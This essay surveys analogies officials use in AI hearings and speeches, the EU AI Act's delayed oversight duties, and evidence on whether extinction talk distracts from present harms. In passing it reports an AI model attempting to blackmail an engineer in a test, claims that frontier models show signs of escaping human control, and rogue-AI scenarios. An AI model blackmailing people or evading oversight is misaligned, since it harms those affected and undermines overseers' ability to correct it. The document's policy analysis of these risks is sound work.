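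The AI Act partly makes up for these weaknesses. Companies must monitor their systems after sale, users have duties too, and Article 27 requires an assessment of whom a system will affect. These additions matter most for gradual failures, because a system can pass every test when it goes on sale and cause harm later, as people stop checking it.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 27 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives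 the committee writing the technical standards time to publish them.

Organizations that make or use AI systems already have one duty related to oversight, which is to address their staff's knowledge of AI. This has applied since February 2025. The original text required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, while the amended version requires measures to support its development. A benefits office using a model like the Dutch one will not have to assess the model's effects on people's rights until almost seven years after the Dutch government resigned, at the earliest.

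## Films, social media and the atomic bomb in AI hearings and speeches

The Dutch benefits affair broke while European lawmakers were working on the AI Act. American senators had no AI scandal of that size when they held a hearing on ChatGPT in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released it, so they mostly talked about older technologies. Over the next three years, officials in several countries compared AI with social media, nuclear weapons, the early internet and a few films.

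| Speaker | Date | Reference case | Failure mode named | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | May 2023 | Social media | Predators and toxic content that endanger children | Testing, disclosure and liability |
| Sen. Lindsey Graham | May 2023 | Nuclear power plants | Powerful products that nobody oversees | An agency that issues licenses |
| António Guterres, UN | June 2023 | Nuclear war and the agency that inspects nuclear sites | A threat to human survival | A similar agency for AI |
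| Rishi Sunak, Britain | October 2023 | Pandemics, nuclear war and the UN climate panel | Misuse by terrorists, loss of control | A testing institute and an expert panel |
| President Joe Biden, according to an aide | October 2023 | *Mission: Impossible* and voice cloning | A rogue AI, convincing fakes | An executive order |
| Rep. Gerald Connolly | December 2023 | A flawed skin cancer model | Wrong diagnoses | Research and federal standards |
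| Ding Xuexiang, China | January 2025 | Pandora's box and car brakes | Reckless competition between countries | Rules agreed through the UN |
| Sen. Ted Cruz | May 2025 | The early internet | Too much regulation | Temporary exemptions from federal rules |
| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi | June 2025 | *The Matrix* | Machines that escape human control | A law requiring advanced AI to share human values |
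| Rep. Seth Moulton | June 2025 | The Geneva Conventions | Extreme uses of AI by adversaries | An international agreement |
| Rep. Eric Burlison | April 2026 | *Star Trek* | None | None, though he asked how districts could attract AI companies |

Many of these officials had favored a similar remedy before they made the comparison, and some who cited the same case disagreed about what to do, although most of the remedies seem to follow naturally from the comparisons.

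### Social media as the missed chance

Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, opened the hearing of May 16, 2023, by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice. He then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", according to the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). He wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and pay for the harm they cause. Axios (2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the hearing's policy themes.

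Blumenthal returned to the comparison at the next two hearings. In July he said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September he said that once the AI horse got out of the barn, it would be even harder to contain than social media, according to another statement from his office.

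The comparison quickly led senators to Section 230, which shields online services from liability. Senator Richard Durbin recalled that Congress had wanted to give a new industry breathing space, and said he was unhappy with the outcome. Graham described a mother who complains three times that bullies are using an app to torment her child. The company never answers, the child dies by suicide, and the family cannot sue.

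In June 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to deny Section 230's protection to companies that make generative AI. The bill did not pass, but it closely matches the social media reference case. A senator who started from nuclear weapons would have had little reason to begin with Section 230.

That is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the committee was already working on social media. Durbin mentioned that it had unanimously approved four bills on child abuse and social media the week before, and Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn were already sponsoring the Kids Online Safety Act. They may have cited social media because they were working on it, in which case the same earlier concern led to both the comparison and the bill.

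Other senators found different problems in the same case. Alex Padilla, from California, said social media companies had neglected content moderation in languages other than English, and asked whether AI companies would do the same. Chris Coons was concerned about elections and about algorithms that outsiders could not examine. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has many songwriters, talked instead about Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a lot of money. She wanted AI companies to get artists' consent and pay them. Each senator seems to have focused on the part of the past that matched their existing interests.

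The social media example also suggests that officials notice gradual failures as well as sudden ones. Its harms built up over more than a decade, and no single accident revealed them. Yet the most popular remedy was liability, which works best for someone who can show a court what happened and who was responsible, like the grieving mother in Graham's example. Liability would do less for a population that had gradually stopped checking what it reads.

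Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the comparison. "This is not social media," he told Senator Amy Klobuchar, because a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change the result before anyone else sees it. But he conceded that the content could spread through social media. Klobuchar had just given an example that didn't depend on how the content spread. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and it directed voters to an invented address.

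### What *Mission: Impossible* added to the executive order

In 2023 Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" the executive order on AI that Biden signed on October 30. Its evidence was a remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

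The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who writes about fiction and policy, thinks news outlets exaggerated the story. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, he traces it to a long Associated Press article that also described months of meetings with advisers, cabinet members, technology executives and civil society groups. Reed told the agency that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Drezner suspects the fakes made more of an impression on Biden, and the film on Reed.

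The dates support Drezner. The film opened in American theaters on July 12, 2023, and the White House announced on July 21 that it was already developing an executive order. Unless Biden saw the film very early, it cannot have prompted the work on the order.

The order's contents suggest the same conclusion. At a hearing that December, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace explained that the order used emergency powers to make companies notify the government about powerful new AI systems and share their safety test results. The order also gave federal agencies about 150 tasks. Its definition of the models it covered mentioned three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Evading human control fits the Entity, but AI researchers had warned about it for years.

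The order also required companies to report large clusters of computers, a rule with no parallel in the film. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had recommended a similar rule to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The order also called for guidance on labeling AI-generated content. This is relevant to the fakes Biden had seen, but leading AI companies had already promised in July to develop such labels.

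*WarGames* led Reagan to ask a question that officials had to answer, but no similar exchange links the Entity to any clause in Biden's order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Bombs, power plants and climate science

At the May 2023 hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody knew. Graham made a more practical comparison to nuclear power plants, which he said nobody can build without a license from a federal commission. He wanted an agency that could give AI companies licenses and take them away, and Altman agreed.

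Atomic bombs and nuclear power plants rely on the same physics, but governments regulate them differently. The main worry about a bomb is who has one, so governments negotiate treaties, track uranium and send inspectors. With a power plant, people also worry about how the operator runs it from day to day, so there are rules on training, maintenance and reporting mistakes. These rules are much closer to what would be needed to prevent oversight erosion.

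Most officials who compared AI to nuclear technology had the bomb in mind. In June 2023, Guterres said the world should take seriously the scientists who ranked AI with nuclear war as a threat to humanity. He favored an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman had cited the IAEA as a precedent a month earlier.

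Guterres soon mentioned other models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Coons had already suggested the IPCC at the May hearing because it helped countries agree on the facts even when they disagreed about what to do. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel can assess evidence but has no power to inspect anyone, so it is closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA.

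In a speech on October 26, 2023, Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted experts who had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, since it was hard to write sensible laws for something the government didn't yet fully understand. He announced an institute to test AI models and proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

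The following week Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI but created no binding duties. Guterres and Sunak had both invoked nuclear war, but Guterres wanted an agency like the IAEA, while Sunak wanted more research before any law. The size of the danger they described evidently didn't determine how much regulation they wanted.

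Chinese officials have tended to use metaphors rather than past events. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to both Ali Baba's cave and Pandora's box. He said drivers cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless they trust the brakes. He also warned that reckless competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large, visible danger that people ignore. The gray rhino describes a gradual failure better than most of the comparisons in the table, but it is not a case that an investigator could study.

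In 2026 the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most capable AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

Examples from terrorism, like the atomic bomb, drew attention to who can get hold of dangerous technology. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate subcommittee in September 2023 about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. He also described the battle of Mosul in 2016, when the Islamic State flew more than 300 missions in one month with drones that typically cost $650. At the same hearing, Senator Mitt Romney said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI. He listed ideas he had heard,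 including an international agreement, a new agency, a trial period before release and tracking the most powerful chips. Such measures might help keep weapons from terrorists, but most would do little to prevent a hospital from relying too heavily on its software.

### Hatz's defense of the nuclear analogy

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually argue that the technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a specific military technology made from rare materials, and governments controlled them from the beginning. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and people can copy a finished model like any other file. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb would do, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.

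Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts most of the claimed differences between AI and nuclear technology but argues that an analogy can be useful without providing a model to copy. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivals might behave, and it can warn people about what failed. It can also make ambitious proposals seem less absurd, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

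The Baruch Plan illustrates the second and third uses. In 1946 the United States proposed to the UN that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to lock in the American lead. One work Hatz reviews concludes that an AI agreement is unlikely to succeed if it permanently favors the country that is ahead. Others describe it as encouraging that the great powers discussed giving up control of the bomb at all.

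Soviet spies learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, despite its tight security. One researcher therefore argues against postponing AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and there would be little time left to do the work.

The works Hatz reviews are much more skeptical about the IAEA than Guterres or Altman are. They point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and that software is harder to find than uranium. Some authors suggest monitoring advanced computer chips instead, because these are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

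Hatz's argument is convincing about scholars who have time to examine the differences, but less reassuring about officials, who often mention a precedent in one sentence of a speech. The selection of works also favored the analogy, because Hatz excluded articles that made no recommendations for AI. An article that concluded only that nuclear history had nothing to teach would probably not have been among the 43.

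A newer group of works in the review, on power plants and other hazardous industries, recommends that developers prove their systems are safe enough before using them, encourage staff to take safety seriously, and report accidents and near misses. Near-miss reports matter for gradual failures because they can reveal, before anything goes badly wrong, that people have stopped checking. Nuclear power is therefore the part of nuclear history most relevant to everyday oversight. Graham raised it, but advocates of treaties mostly leave it out.

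### The early internet and RAND's four technologies

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, drew a lesson from the 1990s that was nearly the opposite of Durbin's. At a hearing in May 2025 he praised the light regulation of the early internet and announced a bill modeled on it. The bill, which he introduced that September, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

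Cruz and Durbin were largely talking about the same policy. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of its hands-off approach to the internet. The facts of the case don't determine where the story should end. People who want restraint end it with the success of American technology companies, while people who want regulation continue it to the harms of social media.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) offers a way to choose between such comparisons by describing four technologies and considering which kinds of AI each one resembles.

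| Technology | Security or safety risks | High barriers to development | Controllable physical parts | Kind of AI its rules might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous AI that needs scarce, trackable resources |
| The internet | No | Decreasing over time | Yes | AI with minimal risks |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Uncertain, since Vermeer advises caution |
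| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous AI that many people can obtain |

According to Vermeer, the internet's creators saw no obvious threat to human safety, while people have associated AI with such threats from the start. Vermeer therefore thinks anyone who wants to govern AI like the internet has to explain how that approach would deal with serious risks. Cruz's comparison works for a program that recommends songs but is a poor guide to one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

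The nuclear model was partly successful. President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Vermeer attributes much of this to controls on things inspectors can find, such as fissile material and missiles. Efforts to protect knowledge worked less well, and leaked secrets could not be made secret again.

In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. But that consensus did not carry over to newer methods. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of the rules. Other researchers had known about the experiment but had not stopped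 it.

Encryption is the most useful of the four for thinking about gradual failures, because the rules caused one. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption to keep it from enemies, so engineers designed standards that also allowed a weak version for foreign customers. Those weak options stayed in use for decades, long after the policy had changed. In 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities connected to them in a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

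None of the characteristics in Vermeer's comparison concerns whether a technology fails suddenly or gradually. An official could carefully use the method to choose the most suitable precedent and still end up with rules that cover only dangers with an obvious beginning.

### A film clip at a hearing about China

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He then described his planned AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, to align with human values and follow the laws that apply to humans.

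In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi, who worked from the video, objected that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix* and that nobody knows how to guarantee either requirement. But the proposal was broader than a law written around a machine army, which might have required an off switch or banned armed robots. A duty to align AI with human values could in principle also cover gradual misalignment, although a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty that nobody knows how to meet.

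The film was a small part of the hearing, which was mostly about beating China. Representative Ritchie Torres asked a witness about comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project, and predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else. The scholars in Hatz's review generally reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is much more than a weapon. Moulton also worried about China, but wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

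Representative Neal Dunn used a more recent example than a film when he asked about a test in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, tried to reassure him by explaining how testing could reduce the risk, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better.

A year before the Hugging Face break-in, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, warned that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. The timing supports the view that an earlier concern led both to his kill-switch bill and to the choice of the break-in as an example.

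By April 2026, members of Congress were voicing alarm about AI without referring to films. At a House roundtable, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", and Representative Dave Min feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for the effects of AI. Many members mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. The only reference to science fiction was praise from Representative Burlison, who said AI in manufacturing was "the closest thing to Star Trek" he had ever seen, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), which reposts an Associated Press report.

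The members' fears also varied more than you would expect if they were all drawing on the same story. One worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to carry out a lethal action.

### Optimism and rivalry in six Senate hearings

If frightening stories dominated these discussions, a study of the transcripts should show it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped short passages by theme to find the assumptions that industry representatives and senators shared.

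The first assumption was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped AI would help cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that current systems could not. Senators later repeated these hopes with fewer qualifications. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is best known for warning about AI, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

The second assumption was that nobody could stop AI. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen and compared the situation to a gold rush. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies were defending the country's values and its lead over China. Leach argues that these assumptions helped the industry by making strict limits seem futile or unpatriotic and drawing attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and energy use.

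These findings are a serious problem for the idea that scary stories control AI policy. A senator who expects huge benefits from AI and fears losing to China has good reasons to regulate lightly, regardless of which films they have seen. Mace made this argument in December 2023, when she said that the AI "genie" was out of the bottle, that holding back American innovation would not stop China, and that every other risk would seem tame if the United States fell behind.

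Three months earlier, Alstott had used the same image to argue the opposite, that oversight should come before companies release dangerous systems because nobody could put the genie back afterward. The two disagreed about whether the dangerous technology was already out.

Leach's study gives examples of each assumption but does not count how often they came up, so it cannot show that they were more common than fear. Leach also looked for ideas about progress and for the industry's view of the public interest, and a researcher looking for stories of disaster in the same transcripts would have found plenty. Senators could believe in progress and fear disaster at the same time. Blumenthal believed AI was inevitable and dismissed a pause, but in September 2023 he and Hawley published a plan to license the makers of powerful models.

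The witness figures are also inconsistent. Leach gives the total as 21 in one place but later states that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Of the 21 people listed in the appendix, eight belong only to the technology industry, three combine it with academic or ethics research, and two used to work in it. The industry's share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, with the higher figure including people who had left the industry, such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders. Technology companies were clearly well represented, but Leach's claim that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented them goes too far.

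### Slow failures that got little follow-up

People did describe gradual failures at these hearings. In May 2023, Blumenthal asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about labels that would show how accurate an AI model is. Altman said most users knew they had to check its answers, but he worried that as models improved, people would use "less and less of their own discriminating thought process". He had raised this problem, known as automation bias, without being asked, but Blumenthal's next question was about jobs.

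Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, gave the senators an example of an institution failing slowly. "Missions drift," he said. OpenAI had promised at its founding to work for humanity without needing to make money, and seven years later it depended heavily on Microsoft. The example had a named organization, a written promise and a measurable change, so it could have served as a reference case for gradual misalignment.

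Hawley came close to the same subject when he asked about AI that learns exactly what holds each person's attention. Altman agreed that this was a concern but said that OpenAI did not have an advertising-based business model. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. That shows why a promise about a business model is a weak safeguard against gradual change, though it doesn't prove that the company designs its products to hold people's attention.

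Marcus also proposed a remedy that could help with slow failures. He wanted a safety review before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, and an agency that would monitor AI systems afterward and could recall them. The senators and witnesses then talked mostly about licenses. These can require continued monitoring, but the discussion focused on whether companies should need them and who should issue them.

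Connolly, the senior Democrat at the December 2023 hearing, gave the clearest example of a quiet technical failure. Researchers had trained a model to recognize skin cancer in photographs, and it seemed to work until they discovered that it was responding to the rulers dermatologists place beside suspicious spots. Connolly said the error could have been a matter of life and death, and used it to argue for more research and for federal leadership on standards. The researchers had caught the error by asking how the model reached its answers, and the staff of a busy clinic would need time and training to do the same.

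## Does talk of catastrophe distract from other harms?

Slow failures may have got so little follow-up in the Senate hearings partly because more dramatic dangers took up most of the attention. Researchers started arguing about a similar claim in the spring of 2023. Some said that warnings about human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, while others replied that concern about one AI risk tends to strengthen concern about the rest. At first, hardly anyone on either side collected evidence.

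### The argument over extinction

In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many others called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. It cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" steered the discussion toward imagined digital minds (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices (DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise asked people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science."

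At the end of that month, leading researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected to such talk. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other people are left out.

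*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a society can end up focused on one danger at the expense of others. Richards and colleagues also argue that rules designed for a rogue superintelligence may suit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help contain a runaway system, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

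Politicians and companies also took up the argument. A House of Lords committee in Britain concluded that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. His warning fits poorly with Nature's claim that doomsday talk helps technology companies, although Meta released its models openly and had more to lose than most from limits on open release.

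Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped organize the extinction statement, replied for the other side in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present harms and extinction risk share some causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended, and competition rewards companies that skip safety checks. They used the Dutch benefits scandal as an example, and proposed independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions as remedies for both kinds of problem. They conceded that the two sometimes need different work.

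The philosopher Huw Price defended attention to extinction on other grounds in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), using the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He also thought that limited time and money were a reason to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. Price's argument is a good one for putting extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't show that a legislature would then have time for everything else.

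*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps and questions each one. For instance, if investment in AI and fear of extinction both rose in 2023, the release of ChatGPT may have caused both.

The dispute continued in late 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. Gebru said in an interview that the real problem was "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control over its own regulation, as technology leaders lobbied for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws (Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026)). Gebru's argument doesn't depend on attention being limited. Researchers testing it would need to examine what companies asked legislators for, since they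 would learn little from counting hearings.

### Limited time in a legislature

The theory behind crowding out comes mostly from the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, in books such as *The Politics of Attention* (2005). People, including the leaders of a legislature, can think seriously about only a few things at once. Legislatures partly get around this limit by dividing work among committees, which can handle many subjects at the same time. But a major new law usually needs floor time and the interest of party leaders, both of which are scarce, so many issues wait for years and then move quickly.

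On this theory, two AI problems should compete less for committee hearings than at later stages. A hearing on runaway AI agents doesn't prevent another committee from holding one on benefits software, but the two subjects may well compete when their supporters want floor time or a place in the same large bill. They may also take time from an issue unrelated to AI, such as shipping, in which case both could gain.

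The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers see whether a new threat displaces an old one. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also reports that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. But a survey of 1,858 British residents, questioned in 2019 and again in June 2020, found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen.

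People can evidently stay worried about a problem while talking about it less. Legislation depends mostly on what legislators discuss, because a senator who privately worries about oversight erosion but never raises it will not get a clause into a bill.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

The best experimental test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which measured worry in three online survey experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

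Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

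Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated only AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that people might be combining two judgments in that rating, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

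| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10 scale) | Not used | Not used | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Not used | Not used | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
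| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level after adjustment for multiple tests.

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings in the last four rows should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates in those rows rose instead, though only one increase was statistically significant after the adjustment.

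The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found a small increase. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a drop of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for the people it tested. However, the studies differed in that Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate one statement per category, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

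In Study 3, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes told the university's press office that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

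The survey is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about legislatures. The survey questions reminded every participant of immediate harms, while a legislator choosing the subject of a hearing gets no such reminder. Participants also read a few headlines once, but officials may hear about the same danger for months.

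The ratings may also miss effects on decisions. Gilovich's cues, for example, changed students' advice but not their ratings of similarity. Study 2 measured support for AI policies, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction claim on ratings of risk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also treat the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

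A separate message test with 1,063 people suggests that extinction may not compete very strongly for the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Policies, searches and grants in 2023

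An online analysis from late 2023 looked outside the laboratory for signs that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. It compared periods before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worried about extinction, but disclosed this and described each strand of evidence as weak on its own.

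Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness.

That contrast fits the theory of limited attention, because a summit has room for only a few sessions while an executive order can keep growing. But the organizers had planned a meeting about extreme risks and said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. They might not have held a summit without the fear of extinction.

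The analysis also used Google search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, AI ethics organizations and individual critics. For ten topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with more interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with less interest in AI ethics and copyright (about 0.3 standard deviations less for copyright). But total searches about copyright and AI ethics still rose after the spring, so the negative estimates mean only that they might have risen further without the interest in extinction.

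These estimates depend on the assumption that the unmeasured influences on each topic were independent of one another. A lawsuit by artists or a new AI product could easily violate this assumption, which the author acknowledged was unrealistic.

Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. Two large foundations continued to support their organizations. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, compared with $570,000 for five years in 2021. In November, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often decide on grants many months in advance, so a few months of data could not show a slower shift. The analysis makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether these harms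 became a lower priority in Congress.

Some evidence also challenges the premise that extinction dominated public debate. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. In a study of news media in 27 countries, existential risks were the fifth most prominent of six categories of AI risk.

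Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that he had been wrong, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals' opinions separately from the work of advocacy groups that influence policy, and thought the distraction had not happened in either case. Among the groups, he thought, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with Biden's order. Trump ended both the safety and the ethics provisions when he revoked that order in 2025.

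### Sudden and gradual failures are a different comparison

Most of this evidence compares catastrophes with present harms. Testing whether vivid cases crowd out gradual failures requires a different comparison, because catastrophes and present harms can each be sudden or gradual.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | A fake recording of a candidate spreads the night before an election | A benefits office slowly stops checking its software |
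| Catastrophe | An AI system disables a country's power grid and resists shutdown | Institutions hand over decisions until nobody can take them back |

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, "immediate harms" could include examples from both boxes in the top row. If an extinction headline made people think more about fake recordings and less about the benefits office, the average rating for immediate harms might not change, even though attention had shifted from a gradual failure to a sudden one.

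A committee that stopped discussing extinction and turned to present harms, as the critics recommend, could spend all its time on deepfakes and data breaches. It might then do less about gradual failures than a committee that worried about people slowly losing control.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Counts of what legislators discuss can also mislead. In an invented example, a researcher goes through a year of hearings and finds 50 mentions of AI failures, 10 of them about gradual failures. After a dramatic incident, the next year's hearings contain 150 mentions, 15 of them about gradual failures.

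| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions of AI failures | 50 | 150 |
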